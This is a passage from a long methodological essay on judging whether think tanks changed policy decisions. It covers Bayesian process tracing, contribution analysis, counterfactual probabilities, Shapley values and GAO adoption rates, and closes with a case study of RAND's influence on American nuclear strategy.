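| Ministry cites the study | 60% | 30% | 2 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Distinctive number copied into a draft after a briefing | 30% | 3% | 10 | 5 | 83% |
| Official's evidence that the option predated the study | 15% | 60% | 0.25 | 1.25 | 56% |

The citation is weak evidence of influence because ministries often cite studies that changed nothing. The number is much stronger evidence because it would be unlikely to appear without the study. The official's evidence weakens the think tank's claim but doesn't refute it, since ministries keep many options on file and the study may be the reason they chose this one. If the think tank had claimed only to have supplied the number, the official's evidence would hardly have mattered.

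The final figure, 56 per cent, is the evaluator's confidence that the study made a difference, not the share of the credit it deserves. IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* notes that the method can explain how a cause produced an effect but cannot estimate the effect's size.

The pieces of evidence have to be independent. Suppose one junior official copied the number from the study and also added the footnote. Once the evaluator knows about the number, the citation is almost certain to be there whether or not the study affected the choice of option, so its multiplier should be about 1 instead of 2. That lowers the odds to 0.625, or 38 per cent, so the claim is no longer more likely than not. Matching accounts from two colleagues in interviews may not be independent either, because the colleagues may have agreed on a story. Beach and Raimondo treat accounts as independent only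 if the evaluator can show that they are.

The result also depends on the starting probability. The three multipliers combine to 5, which raises a starting probability of 5 per cent to 21 per cent, and one of 50 per cent to 83 per cent. An evaluator who starts high because the think tank is famous has decided much of the result in advance, so the starting figure should rest on something external, such as how likely the ministry was to choose the option without the think tank.

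Evaluators disagree about how useful the numbers are. *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* (Befani and Stedman-Bryce, 2017) applies formal updating to the Ghanaian campaign and argues that explicit criteria make evaluators less likely to notice only favourable evidence. Beach and Raimondo consider formal updating impractical in many evaluations and advise leaving figures out of final reports unless the evaluator can estimate the likelihoods meaningfully. Their caution seems right for published conclusions, where "56 per cent" looks more exact than the guesses behind it. The arithmetic is still worth doing privately, because it makes the evaluator ask how often a citation would appear even if the think tank had not changed the decision.

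### Interviews and lost records

Most people with first-hand knowledge of how a decision was made took part in it, so they have a stake in how it is described. An interviewer who begins by asking how useful a think tank's report was will hear about the report even if it had little influence. It is better to ask how the decision was made and see whether the interviewee mentions the report.

Interviews are also limited by what people remember. When the Bank's evaluators interviewed staff several years after the events, they learned whom the staff had met and how often, but little of what anyone had said. The domestic think tank answered written questions with a brief statement that was specific on only one topic. The evaluators compared drafts instead, because the text of a dated draft does not depend on who recounts the events.

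Missing records are harder to interpret, because nothing may have happened, nobody may have written it down, or the evaluator may not have been able to get the document. A missing record counts more strongly against a claim if the record would probably have survived. In an invented example, 90 per cent of briefings leave a trace in a ministry's calendar, so an empty calendar multiplies the odds that a briefing took place by 0.1. If the ministry deletes most old calendars and only 10 per cent of briefings leave a trace, the multiplier is 0.9, and an empty calendar barely changes the odds.

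When one step has no record, the evaluator can look at the steps before and after it. The Bank's team could not confirm that the head of state's advisers had used the Bank's report in preparing his speech. They knew from Bank staff that there had been meetings with these advisers, that official documents framed the problems much as the Bank had, that the Bank's version came first, and that no other published report used a similar framing. They could reasonably infer that the advisers had used the report, but both versions could have come from an unpublished government paper that the evaluators would not have seen.

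### Contribution analysis, outcome harvesting and elimination

Process tracing is demanding, and many evaluators use a broader approach called contribution analysis. John Mayne introduced it in 1999 as a way to build a credible account of a programme's performance from monitoring data. *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (Nielsen and Lemire, 2026) traces how it became an alternative to experiments for complex programmes. The evaluator sets out the causal question, builds a theory of change, gathers the existing evidence for each link, and writes a first version of the contribution claim along with the objections to it. The evaluator then collects new evidence on the weak points and revises the claim, repeating the cycle if necessary.

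Mayne's conditions for accepting the claim, as listed in TASO's *Contribution analysis*, are fairly strict. The programme must rest on a reasoned theory, its staff must have carried out the planned activities, the evidence must confirm the expected chain of results, and the evaluator must have assessed the other influences. If all four hold, the evaluator can conclude that the programme was a necessary part of a set of causes that together were enough to produce the result. Mayne (2012) argues in *Making causal claims* that such a cause still makes a difference.

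Contribution analysis does not prescribe how to collect or weigh evidence, so it is flexible but uneven in quality. Mayne and Befani proposed in 2014 that evaluators use process tracing tests within it. The World Bank's evaluators reviewed their own work and found that they used contribution analysis too little or inconsistently, which was part of the reason they issued guidance in 2026. The method is also resource-intensive. Nielsen and Lemire quote two practitioners who said they could not promise a rigorous analysis of more than a few causal questions.

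The Hewlett Foundation commissioned a contribution analysis of the Modernizing Foreign Assistance Network, an American coalition that campaigns for more effective aid and that the foundation had supported for years. Three evaluators worked closely with the network to study the period from 2008 to 2016, according to *William and Flora Hewlett Foundation*, a project page by RK Evaluation & Strategies, one of the firms involved. They examined four policy efforts: President Obama's 2010 directive on global development, a 2016 law on aid transparency, an initiative to send more aid money directly to local organisations, and a rewrite of the 1961 Foreign Assistance Act that Congress never passed. Including a failure was a good choice because it allowed the evaluators to check which of the network's tactics were also present when it lost.

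*MFAN Evaluation Finds Focused, Effective Coalition Shaping Foreign Assistance Policy*, by the network's leaders Ingran, San Martin and Veillette (2017), reports as its main finding that the network "helped mainstream reform principles" in the debate over aid. It also reports that the members achieved more together than they would have alone, and that their work with Congress built bipartisan support, which led to reform-friendly language in many aid bills. The missed opportunities it mentions include congressional directives that still limited how flexibly agencies could spend. These findings about the coalition's effect on the debate are plausible, but they are weaker than a claim that the 2010 directive would have read differently without the network. They also come from surveys and interviews in a study that involved the network and its funder throughout.

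Outcome harvesting, which Ricardo Wilson-Grau developed with colleagues, starts from results and works backwards. The evaluator collects changes in what officials and others did, planned or not, and writes a short statement of each change and how the organisation contributed. Knowledgeable outsiders then confirm or dispute the statements. This suits think tanks, whose opportunities are hard to predict. But the organisation usually proposes the outcomes, so failures tend to be left out, and the outsiders who agree to check the statements are often sympathetic to it.

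Michael Scriven, a philosopher who helped found evaluation as a discipline, proposed a method that starts from the decision and is a stricter test of the organisation's influence. The evaluator lists every plausible cause, works out what evidence each would typically leave, and rules out those whose evidence is missing. Detectives and doctors investigating a death reason in much the same way. The method depends on a complete list, because the evaluator cannot rule out a cause that nobody thought of, and the remaining causes will get credit for its effect. More than one cause may also remain. The Bank's evaluators first treated the direct route through officials and the route through the domestic think tank as rival explanations, then found that both had operated and reinforced each other.

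Outcome harvesting is the cheapest way for an organisation reviewing a year's work to find candidate claims. A funder who doubts one of those claims would do better to test it by elimination and then by process tracing.

### The dispute over attribution

All of these methods can support a finding of contribution. Evaluators have disagreed for years about whether any can support attribution, and the sceptics have had the stronger case. In a post from around 2010, On Think Tanks asked whether anyone could credit a single actor with 10, 20 or 75 per cent of a policy, and called clear links between research and policy rare and "often, in my opinion, made up". The post also argued that officials are ultimately the ones who influence policy, because they choose whether to let research influence them. Befani (2016), in *Clearing the fog*, wrote that evaluators broadly agreed that estimating net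 effects could not capture the many causes of a policy change, and suggested instead testing whether a clearly defined process had taken place. Siar adds that crediting one study is usually wrong because officials draw on a body of research.

*Say it with confidence* (2025), a later article from the same think tank specialists, On Think Tanks, explains why its writer changed position after years of telling clients that "Attribution is a mirage". The change followed interviews with dozens of people about the Alliance for Health Policy and Systems Research, a body within the World Health Organization. Ministers, senior researchers and civil society leaders named health policies that the Alliance had strengthened, and said the changes would not have happened without its sustained support. The article argues that agreement among a diverse group of people who lived through a change that an organisation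 was instrumental is evidence of impact, and that discounting it for lack of a control group is "methodological purism". Aidan Muller, commenting on a draft, suggested that one credible source can sometimes be enough, as it can be for a news story.

A sceptic could reasonably object that some of the careers interviewees described had grown out of the Alliance's own grants and connections. Beach and Raimondo say evaluators should corroborate accounts from people with a stake in a programme. Dozens of interviews are also weaker evidence than they seem if the interviewees belong to one community and have been telling each other the same story for twenty years. The 2025 article concedes that the interviews were not an evaluation and so did not have to meet an evaluation's standards.

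Defenders of insider testimony can argue that only insiders saw what happened, and that an evaluator who rejects their accounts will miss most private influence. The article recommends choosing informants carefully and allows for checking their accounts against each other. The Ghanaian case partly supports this view, since the strongest evidence there was an official's statement. But that statement was strong because the authority had earlier dismissed the report, whereas the Alliance's admirers had not earlier dismissed its work.

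Much of the disagreement comes from the word "attribution". The sceptics use it to mean assigning a share of the credit, and their case against doing that is strong. If a law needed both a scandal and a ready draft, there is no fact about what percentage of the credit belongs to the draft. The insiders claimed instead that particular changes would not have happened without the Alliance. However confident they are, that is still a claim of contribution, and evaluators can test it one decision at a time, using the insiders' word as one piece of evidence among several.

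People who commission evaluations keep asking how much an organisation contributed. Nielsen and Lemire describe how Giel Ton, working with Mayne, responded by developing "contribution scores" that rank the importance of different causes. A ranking may be defensible where the evidence is good, but it cannot be turned into percentage shares. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, acknowledged in its own account of its influence that it could not directly attribute policy change to its efforts. The Aspen Institute, in *How to Measure Impact in the Ideas Business* (2018), praised it for saying so.

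## Estimating what would have happened anyway

An evaluator using process tracing to reconstruct a single decision needs a starting estimate of how likely that decision was without the think tank. Studies of many decisions can help because they show how often governments change policy and, in a few cases, what difference advice made.

### The change in probability

The effect of an organisation's act on a decision is a difference between two probabilities:

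effect = P(decision with the act) − P(decision without the act)

The estimated chances of a government decision with and without a think tank's work need the same deadline. In a hypothetical case, an institute publishes a draft rule that would require companies to report cyberattacks. Without the draft, the ministry would have a 50 per cent chance of issuing such a rule within three years. With it, the chance is 65 per cent. The draft's effect is 15 percentage points, whether or not the ministry issues the rule.

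If the ministry issues the rule, the institute will want to know how likely it is that its draft made the difference. Out of 100 ministries in the same position, 65 would issue the rule with the draft available, and 50 of those would have issued it without the draft. The draft therefore made the difference in 15 of the 65 cases, or 23 per cent. This assumes that the draft did not deter any ministry from issuing the rule, as a clumsy campaign can. The 23 per cent figure is a sensible starting probability for process tracing.

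The probability that a decision would have happened anyway also limits how much a think tank can have contributed to it. If a decision was 60 per cent likely anyway, no advice can have raised its chance by more than 40 percentage points. An evaluator can apply this limit without knowing what anyone said in a private meeting.

The formula works for claims about the form of a decision too, if the evaluator treats the disputed clause as the decision.

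### Decisions that were coming anyway

When a government is nearly certain to make a decision eventually, a think tank's estimated effect depends heavily on the deadline chosen. Suppose a government is under growing pressure to set security standards for hospital networks. The chance that it acts within two years is 60 per cent with a think tank's help and 20 per cent without it. Within six years, the chance is 95 per cent either way. The think tank's effect is 40 percentage points at two years and zero at six.

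A better measure for such cases is how much earlier the organisation made the decision happen, meaning the expected date without its act minus the expected date with it. In another invented example, the government adopts the standards in March 2026. An evaluator thinks that without the think tank, there was a 25 per cent chance it would have adopted them that same month, a 50 per cent chance a year later, and a 25 per cent chance two years later. The expected gain is 0.5 × 12 plus 0.25 × 24, or 12 months. If the standards prevent two serious breaches a year, the think tank can claim to have prevented about two. It cannot claim the breaches prevented in later years, because the hospitals would have had the standards by then.

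The months gained can be worth more than this if a major attack occurs during them, or less if the early standards are worse than the ones officials would have written a year later and nobody revises them.

### Evidence from many decisions at once

The broadest evidence on how often American national policy changes comes from Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, who followed 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington. According to Endeavors, a research magazine of the University of North Carolina, the team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists, advocates, officials and congressional aides between 1999 and 2002. It also gathered data on the money, staff and lobbyists of 2,221 major players, then waited four years to see who had won. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) reports that 60 per cent of the campaigns failed to change policy. Resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference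 between successful and failed campaigns.

Some of the other 40 per cent of policies would have changed without lobbying, so that figure does not measure lobbying's effect. The study is more useful as a guide to how often existing policy survives. It suggests particular caution about claims to have stopped a change. Existing policy has a strong advantage in Washington, so a think tank that opposed a change that failed was usually backing the likelier outcome.

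The result on resources has limits. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that the two sides' total spending cancels out, but that a small top tier of entrenched groups still affects which policies pass. A review published by the Cato Institute notes Baumgartner and colleagues' point that money does get groups into the policy debate, and that the concerns of the poor are missing from Congress's agenda. A study that starts from issues lobbyists are already working on cannot measure the power to get an issue noticed.

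Researchers running an experiment can estimate what would have happened anyway, which this study could not do, because they choose at random who receives the advice and can compare those people with those who don't receive it. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities for *How Research Affects Policy* (2021). In the first, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of evaluations and changed their beliefs when they heard them. They valued studies with larger samples more, but did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries.

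The second experiment tested whether information changed policy. The researchers invited mayors to a session at the annual convention of the National Confederation of Municipalities, where a speaker explained that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Officials took home a printed brief. Columbia Business School, where Hjort worked, reports that 15 to 24 months later those who attended were 33 per cent more likely to have used the letters. The increase was 10 percentage points, which implies that about 30 per cent would have used the letters without the session and about 40 per cent did with it.

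These are the two probabilities in the formula, and comparing them shows how misleading a count of successes can be. A think tank that ran the session and followed up would have found about 40 in every 100 attending mayors sending the letters. It could have introduced a funder to any of them, and many would have praised the session, but about 30 of the 40 would have sent the letters anyway.

The effect is still impressive for one session and a leaflet. But the researchers had a cheap policy that worked and no reason to oversell it, which isn't true of every adviser. *Do Brazilian mayors use empirical research to make policy choices* (2021), a comment on the experiment, notes that think tanks still seem to reach few local leaders, especially in developing countries, and warns that many motivated groups could each offer mayors a selective piece of the evidence.

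Governments may not act even on research they carried out themselves. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 67 departments in 30 American cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with a national "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes to the wording or design of official letters and messages. The cities adopted the tested version in 27 per cent of cases, and the strength of the evidence did not strongly predict adoption. A commentary on the paper, *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* (Collins, 2024), points out that cities adopted 25 per cent of the versions that had done worse than the old ones.

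The best predictor was whether the trial had altered a letter the city already sent or had introduced a new one. The cost of new letters does not seem to explain the difference, because DellaVigna and colleagues found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send. They concluded that the main cause was organisational inertia. A department can change an existing letter as part of its yearly routine, but somebody has to take on a new one.

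The findings suggest that a think tank may have a real effect by supplying a department with a usable text, but may add little by showing that the text works. DellaVigna and colleagues also asked researchers and practitioners to predict the results, and both groups expected evidence to matter more than it did. Think tank staff probably share this bias, so they are likely to underestimate how much a government would have done without their research.

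### The auditor's rate

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, keeps unusually good records of what happens to its advice. By fiscal 2025, agencies had implemented 77 per cent of the recommendations GAO had made five years earlier, against a target of 80 per cent, according to its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*. Until then GAO had checked after four years, and the four-year rate fell to 70 per cent in fiscal 2024, from between 75 and 77 per cent in the previous four years. GAO lengthened the window because agencies kept working on its recommendations into the fifth year, which had historically added about 4 points to the rate. The 77 per cent for 2025 is therefore not directly comparable with the 77 per cent for 2020.

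Outside organisations should expect a much lower rate than GAO's. In fiscal 2025, 96 per cent of GAO's engagement resources went to work that Congress had requested or required, so somebody with power over the agency under review usually wanted the answer. GAO staff follow up on each recommendation at least once a year, and that year GAO also sent 31 letters to heads of departments and agencies about the most important recommendations still open. GAO often asks an agency to fix a programme it already runs, while think tanks often ask for a new law or a different strategy.

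In *Understanding Why Federal Oversight Recommendations Stay Open*, Paul (2026), a former assistant inspector general at the Department of Energy, describes hearings, legal mandates and conditions on funding as strong motives for agencies to act. A think tank can impose none of them. Recommendations also advance more readily when they match the agency's own priorities. Even GAO's 77 per cent rate therefore overstates GAO's effect, since agencies must already have been inclined to do some of what it counts.

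The rate is still useful as a check on think tanks' claims. A think tank that reports an 80 per cent adoption rate is claiming a better record than Congress's own auditor, and it more likely scored itself generously. GAO generally gives credit only for full implementation, and Paul notes that agencies sometimes agree to a recommendation on paper with no plan to carry it out.

The rate also limits how much an outside group can add by repeating a GAO recommendation. On average, agencies were already 77 per cent likely to carry out the recommendation within five years, so the group could raise that likelihood by at most 23 percentage points. Similarly, members of Congress are often already pursuing what an outside group proposes. GAO had 277 unresolved recommendations to Congress in early 2026, and GAO's *Recommendations for Congress* reports that members had recently introduced bills that would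 at least partly address 103 of them.

GAO applies a stricter test when it claims a benefit, such as money saved. Its staff must write a report documenting a cause-and-effect link between their work and the result. This is a good rule for think tanks to copy, although GAO's staff are assessing their own work and the causes can be hard to separate. In October 2014, GAO recommended that the White House budget office include tax breaks in a required inventory of federal programmes. The office did so in January 2025, the deadline Congress had since set for a complete inventory, so it is unclear whether the recommendation or the deadline had more influence.

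### Secret and one-off decisions

In national security, an evaluator rarely has a comparison group. The Brazilian experiment was possible because thousands of mayors faced the same inexpensive choice and could largely make it themselves. The United States has only one government deciding how many missiles to build, and the president hears from the armed services, allies and contractors as well as from think tanks. The experiment shows that politicians will act on research when the step is easy and few people object, but it doesn't provide a probability that an evaluator could use for a weapons decision.

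The 27 per cent from the American cities does not apply to defence and intelligence agencies either, but the finding about inertia probably does. They run on existing programmes and budget lines, so advice to amend one of these should be more likely to be adopted than advice to start something new. This inference comes from letters about things like unpaid bills, so it deserves little weight without evidence from the agency concerned.

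The issues Baumgartner and colleagues studied are closer to security policy that Congress makes in public, such as a cybersecurity bill with industry on both sides. Their finding that existing policy usually survives is a reasonable first guess for such policy. It is a poor guide to classified decisions, where a few people can reverse a policy quickly, or keep a bad one for years because no outsider knows enough to object.

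GAO's *Director of National Intelligence* (2026) reports that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, had implemented 76 of 139 recommendations made since July 2011, or 55 per cent. This figure is not comparable with the 77 per cent, because some of the 139 were recent and had had little time to take effect. The recommendations also concern matters such as staffing, security vetting and buildings, so they are weak evidence of how leaders choose a nuclear strategy.

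For a one-off decision, an evaluator has to use the history of that decision to estimate how likely it was without the think tank, and should give a range. Suppose a government agrees to limit a class of anti-satellite weapon. The files show that officials had proposed the limit twice before any think tank wrote about it, and that the finance ministry wanted it because it would save money. An evaluator might judge that the limit was between 50 and 80 per cent likely anyway. The think tank then added at most 20 to 50 percentage points, whatever it said in its private briefings. The range is wide, but it rules out the claim that the limit had little chance without the think tank.

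### When several groups back one decision

The formula gives strange results when several organisations push for the same thing. Suppose Congress passes a bill that three groups, A, B and C, all supported. If support from any two would have been enough, removing any one changes nothing, so each has an effect of zero. If the bill needed all three, it would have failed without any one of them, so each can truthfully claim full credit, and their funders may count three laws when only one passed.

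In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a different way of sharing credit. His method covers every order in which the groups could join the campaign one at a time. In each order, the group whose arrival makes the bill pass gets the credit, and a group's Shapley value is its average credit over all the orders. Three groups can join in six orders. If any two groups are enough to pass the bill, the second to join always gets the credit, and if all three are needed, the third does. Each group is second in two of the six orders and third in two, so its Shapley value is one third in both cases.

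The shares can be unequal. If the bill needed A plus either B or C, perhaps because only A could supply a workable text, then A tips the result whenever it arrives second or third, which happens in four of the six possible orders.

| What the bill needed (invented) | Effect of each group | Sum of effects | Shapley value of each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two of A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| All three | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
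| A, plus either B or C | A: 1; B and C: 0 | 1 | A: 2/3; B and C: 1/6 |

A funder needs both measures because they measure different things. Suppose the bill is worth $2 million to the public, it needs all three groups, and a different foundation pays each group $1 million. Together, the foundations spend $3 million on something worth $2 million. By the simple effect, each foundation gets $2 million of benefit for its $1 million. By the Shapley value, each foundation's share of the benefit is about $670,000, which is less than it spent. The Shapley value is therefore the better measure for adding up results across organisations, or for several funders planning together.

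The Shapley value can mislead a funder who is deciding alone. If all three foundations are needed and the other two have already spent their money, the third should pay its $1 million, since that sum now secures the whole $2 million. If any two groups would have been enough and two are already at work, the third foundation should put its money elsewhere. Its Shapley value is one third in both situations, even though the right decision differs.

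The Shapley value also takes a lot of guesswork, because it requires an estimate of what would have happened for every possible combination of groups, while the simple effect requires only one. Three groups have eight combinations, and the African coalition's 25 members have more than 33 million. An evaluator could only handle that number by assuming that many of the members were interchangeable.

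The shares also depend on who is included in the calculation. If any two of the three groups were enough but the bill also needed a minister's consent, adding the minister gives the minister half the credit and cuts each group's share from one third to one sixth, even though the groups' work is the same. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing credit that the parties can agree to use, so it does not resolve sceptics' doubt that a true percentage exists.

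The simple effect also has a weakness, because it depends on what everyone else would have done. If group A had stayed out, B might have hired A's analysts, or A's funder might have paid someone else to write the same draft. An evaluator who removes A and assumes nothing else would have changed will overstate A's effect. But if every group in the first row of the table withdraws because it expects the others to manage without it, the bill fails.

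Groups that worked closely together can avoid much of this by making one joint claim. In all three rows of the table, the bill would have failed without A, B and C together, so the coalition's effect is 1 and nobody has to decide which group changed the result.

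## RAND and American nuclear strategy, 1948 to 1963

The RAND Corporation, the think tank most closely associated with American nuclear strategy, left an unusually full record of its attempts to influence one-off security decisions. It began in 1946 as an Air Force research project attached to the Douglas aircraft company, and through the 1950s the Air Force was its main sponsor and audience. Analysts could largely choose their own questions, but a study the Air Force disliked had little chance of changing nuclear policy, because the Air Force flew the bombers and dominated the choice of targets.

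Accounts differ widely on how much RAND's work mattered. In a volume marking fifty years of work for the Air Force, RAND described itself as able to affect "the fundamental thinking of the Air Force itself". Popular histories such as Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983) describe a small circle of strategists who worked out how the United States would deter or fight a nuclear war. The historian Bruce Kuklick argued in *Blind Oracles* (2006) that such intellectuals mostly justified choices that others had made on political grounds. Szalai's doctoral dissertation, *Wor(l)ds of Dr. Strangelove* (2014), argues that RAND's ideas spread when they suited the beliefs and rivalries of the people who heard them, even if nobody carried out the recommendations.

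Szalai traces three RAND studies through Air Force files and interviews the Smithsonian recorded with RAND staff in the late 1980s. The files are the better evidence because the interviewees were recalling their own successes some thirty years later. The grades below use the scale of phrases that Beach and Raimondo adapted from the CIA.

### The bombing study

In 1947 RAND's director, Frank Collbohm, put Edwin Paxson in charge of finding the best way to deliver atomic bombs to the Soviet Union. Paxson's team used systems analysis, a method RAND was then developing to compare combinations of aircraft, bombs and tactics by what they cost and what they would destroy. In the final version of the analysis, the team assumed a fixed stock of fissile material and a fixed budget, and looked for the bombs and aircraft that would do the most damage in a first atomic strike. The analysis covered more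 than 400,000 possible combinations. In early 1950 RAND reported that the best choice was a 170,000-pound turboprop bomber, cheap enough for the Air Force to buy in large numbers and overwhelm Soviet defences.

The Air Force wanted and bought the B-52, a jet that weighed nearly twice as much. The dates suggest that RAND had little chance of changing this choice. In January 1949, a year before the final briefings, a member of the board that reviewed new aircraft said the board had already decided on the bomber and Paxson's team could slow down.

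RAND had access to senior officials. In January 1950 Collbohm and Paxson briefed the Air Force chief of staff, then more than 200 officials from across the government, and then General Curtis LeMay, the head of Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that would fly the mission. But by June the board had stopped trying to reconcile the study with its critics.

LeMay had briefly wavered in November 1949, when he told RAND that large numbers of slow aircraft might be better after all. But he questioned the engine costs and sent the analysts back to the Air Force command that had supplied the figures. That command now said its original figures were wrong and that jets cost only a little more. Collbohm and Paxson suspected it of changing the numbers to protect the B-52. They may have been right, but they had no independent figures to check the new ones against.

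The critics also had good arguments, so self-interest does not fully explain the rejection. The study covered only the first wave of an attack, although war plans assumed a campaign of many raids. It left out the hydrogen bomb, which RAND knew was coming, and gave no weight to the lives of the crews. Szalai could not check every criticism against the study because it was still classified when he wrote.

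In September 1950 RAND issued a follow-up that offered one turboprop option and two options for a six-engine jet, without naming a single best aircraft. The Air Force took the jet. A tally of adopted recommendations would include this choice, although the Air Force had wanted a jet all along and RAND had moved towards its sponsor's view. The bombing study almost certainly did not change which aircraft the Air Force bought, but it may have done more to spread systems analysis. Paxson's deputy, Edward Quade, recalled that aircraft companies began producing their own systems analyses to sell weapons to the Pentagon.

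### The basing study

RAND's staff most often name its next large study as their greatest success. In 1951 the Air Force was planning to spend about $3.5 billion on air bases, almost half of it overseas, and asked RAND where the overseas bases should go. Albert Wohlstetter, the analyst who took the request, found the question dull and instead asked how much of the bomber force would survive a Soviet surprise attack.

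| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 1950 | A report warns that a surprise attack could hit bomber bases in Britain at the start of a war |
| May 1951 | Air Force headquarters asks RAND about overseas bases |
| Late spring 1952 | Wohlstetter's first draft says a surprise attack could destroy at least half the bomber force |
| Early 1953 | RAND finishes a short report for the Air Force only, R-244-S |
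| June to October 1953 | An Air Force committee reviews the report and collects comments from each command |
| November 1953 | General Thomas White, the acting chief of staff, ratifies a decision based on the review |
| April 1954 | RAND issues the full version, R-266 |

The full study, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), weighed each base's distance from its targets, the best points for entering Soviet airspace, its supplies and the places where an attack on it could start. A base near the Soviet Union made bombing cheaper but was easier for Soviet bombers to reach. The analysts compared four ways of operating the force and found the planned one the worst. They calculated that by 1956 a surprise attack could destroy almost all of the force on the ground. The study recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using overseas bases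 only for short refuelling stops. It also recommended that the Air Force disperse its aircraft, strengthen its bases and improve its early warning. The analysts rejected refuelling in the air, which LeMay favoured, because it cost so much that fewer bombers would reach their targets.

Quade remembered Wohlstetter giving some ninety briefings. The audiences included LeMay's deputy and about forty colonels at the Pentagon. When the review seemed likely to stall, Wohlstetter and RAND's managers bypassed the committee and appealed to White. The resulting decision required planners to consider the vulnerability of bases in all their work, started a programme to strengthen bases, and ordered that new forward bases be suitable for ground refuelling. It allowed exceptions for political agreements and for "overriding operational requirements", which left LeMay considerable discretion.

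The evidence that RAND influenced this decision is strong, and some of the best of it comes from opponents. Strategic Air Command attacked the study's method and its proposed remedy, but in June 1953 it wrote that it was "in general agreement with the conclusions". The committee found that no command disputed that the planned system was vulnerable. In October an Air Force general worried in writing about what the Navy would say, because the Air Force had spent years calling aircraft carriers expensive and vulnerable, and its own bombers now looked worse. Officers probably would not have worried about this unless they believed the finding.

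The main rival explanation is that the Air Force was already moving in this direction. The warning about Britain came more than a year before the study. In April 1952 Bernard Brodie, another RAND strategist, told an Air Force audience that the service should spread its bombers over more airfields. By RAND's own account, the chief of staff, General Hoyt Vandenberg, had asked it to speed up the work in 1952. Szalai concludes that officers already knew their bases were vulnerable but were shocked by the extent of the danger, which makes RAND's contribution smaller but still real.

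The claim is weaker on implementation. According to Szalai, only a fraction of the recommendations reached the war plan of the time, and the Air Force carried out most of the protective measures only in the late 1950s. By then the Soviet Union had launched its Sputnik satellite, showing that it could build missiles able to reach America, which would have been reason enough for those measures. Meanwhile, LeMay kept pursuing bombers with the range to fly from the United States, along with the tankers the study had advised against. The hydrogen bomb also made some of the proposed strengthening look pointless.

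Collbohm later claimed that the study had cost a few hundred thousand dollars and saved the Air Force more than a billion. According to Szalai's account of the claim, the Air Force saved the money by refuelling in the air instead of building overseas bases. But the study had rejected air refuelling as too expensive, so in this version Collbohm was crediting RAND with its opponent's solution. A funder could have found the error by reading the study's recommendations.

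RAND's report almost certainly contributed to the 1953 decision, which was a response to it. There is about an even chance that the report led the Air Force to protect its bases earlier than it otherwise would have, and the report probably did not change the main way the bombers operated.

Wohlstetter's ideas had wider influence than his recommendations. He argued that a force able to survive an attack and hit back, known as a second-strike force, deters an enemy, while a vulnerable one invites attack. He advised the Gaither Committee, which warned President Eisenhower about vulnerable bombers in 1957, and he made the case publicly in *Foreign Affairs* in 1959. The study very probably helped make vulnerability a central subject of American debate. Brodie thought the argument neglected politics, since an attack was unlikely without a prior crisis. He also thought that keeping bombers on constant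 alert would solve many of the problems.

### Counterforce and the Ann Arbor speech

Counterforce means aiming at an enemy's forces rather than its cities. American war plans already included military targets, but they called for hitting those targets and cities together in one enormous attack. In RAND's version, the United States would instead spare Soviet cities at first, keep weapons in reserve, and use the threat to those cities to bargain for an end to the war.

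Brodie, Charles Hitch and Andrew Marshall set out much of this in a 1954 RAND paper. They did not endorse it, because making war less destructive might also make it more likely. RAND sent later papers to various officers but did not run a briefing campaign, and for several years the idea had little effect. General Thomas Power, who took over Strategic Air Command in 1957, reportedly asked why RAND was so concerned with saving Soviet lives.

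The Air Force became interested in counterforce when it needed an argument against the Navy. Submarines carrying the new Polaris missile would be hard to find, but the missile was too inaccurate to hit much besides cities. In 1958 the Navy argued that a small force of these submarines was enough to deter the Soviet Union, which put the bombers' budget at risk. In May 1959 White, by then chief of staff, feared that this argument would lead to eliminating everything else. Counterforce was a useful reply because it required the accurate weapons that the Air Force had or wanted. In February 1960 RAND's William Kaufmann wrote a paper on Polaris that reached White, and in July White commissioned a study of counterforce from RAND.

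Brigadier General Noel Parrish, who did much to promote the idea inside the Air Force, wrote in an April 1961 memorandum to White that only a long campaign against enemy weapons could justify the extra cost of the planned B-70 bomber. Although Parrish also seems to have sincerely believed in sparing cities, the memorandum is the best evidence in the record for Kuklick's thesis, since it shows an officer matching a strategy to an aircraft the service already wanted.

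Robert McNamara, who became secretary of defense in January 1961, is harder to fit into that thesis. According to Szalai, he arrived favouring Polaris and a small deterrent force, and agreed with an official study that found counterforce desirable in theory but unworkable in practice. He then visited Strategic Air Command and was shocked by how crude the existing war plan was. Hitch and Alain Enthoven, who had both moved from RAND to his staff, arranged for Kaufmann to brief him, and he changed his mind.

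McNamara then put cities and military targets on separate lists, created reserve forces, and had the next war plan, SIOP-63, drawn up with five options. In May 1962 he presented the strategy to NATO ministers in Athens, in a speech that Kaufmann and Henry Rowen wrote. Rowen had worked on the basing study and was now also at the Pentagon. Later that year McNamara told an audience at the University of Michigan that the main objective in a nuclear war should be the destruction of the enemy's forces, "not of his civilian population".

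The case for RAND's influence is strongest for what McNamara said. People who had developed the strategy at RAND wrote the Athens speech, so RAND's work almost certainly shaped it. RAND's influence on the war plan is less certain because there are several rival explanations. John F. Kennedy had campaigned against massive retaliation, Eisenhower's policy of threatening an all-out nuclear response to aggression. The visit had already shocked McNamara, who also wanted more control over the armed services. A reasonable guess is that the new administration was 60 to 80 per cent likely to ask for more options whatever RAND did, so RAND raised the chance of a change by at most 20 to 40 percentage points. RAND probably had more effect on the form of the change, since its analysts had been proposing the separate lists and the reserve.

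McNamara's change of mind would be the best evidence that RAND persuaded someone who had disagreed with it, but the evidence of his earlier view is weaker than it appears. Szalai's source for that view is a memorandum from McNamara to Kennedy of 23 September 1961, which the archive lists under the title "Reject the 'Minimum Deterrence' Extreme". If the title is accurate, the memorandum shows McNamara's later view, and the claim about his earlier one needs another source.

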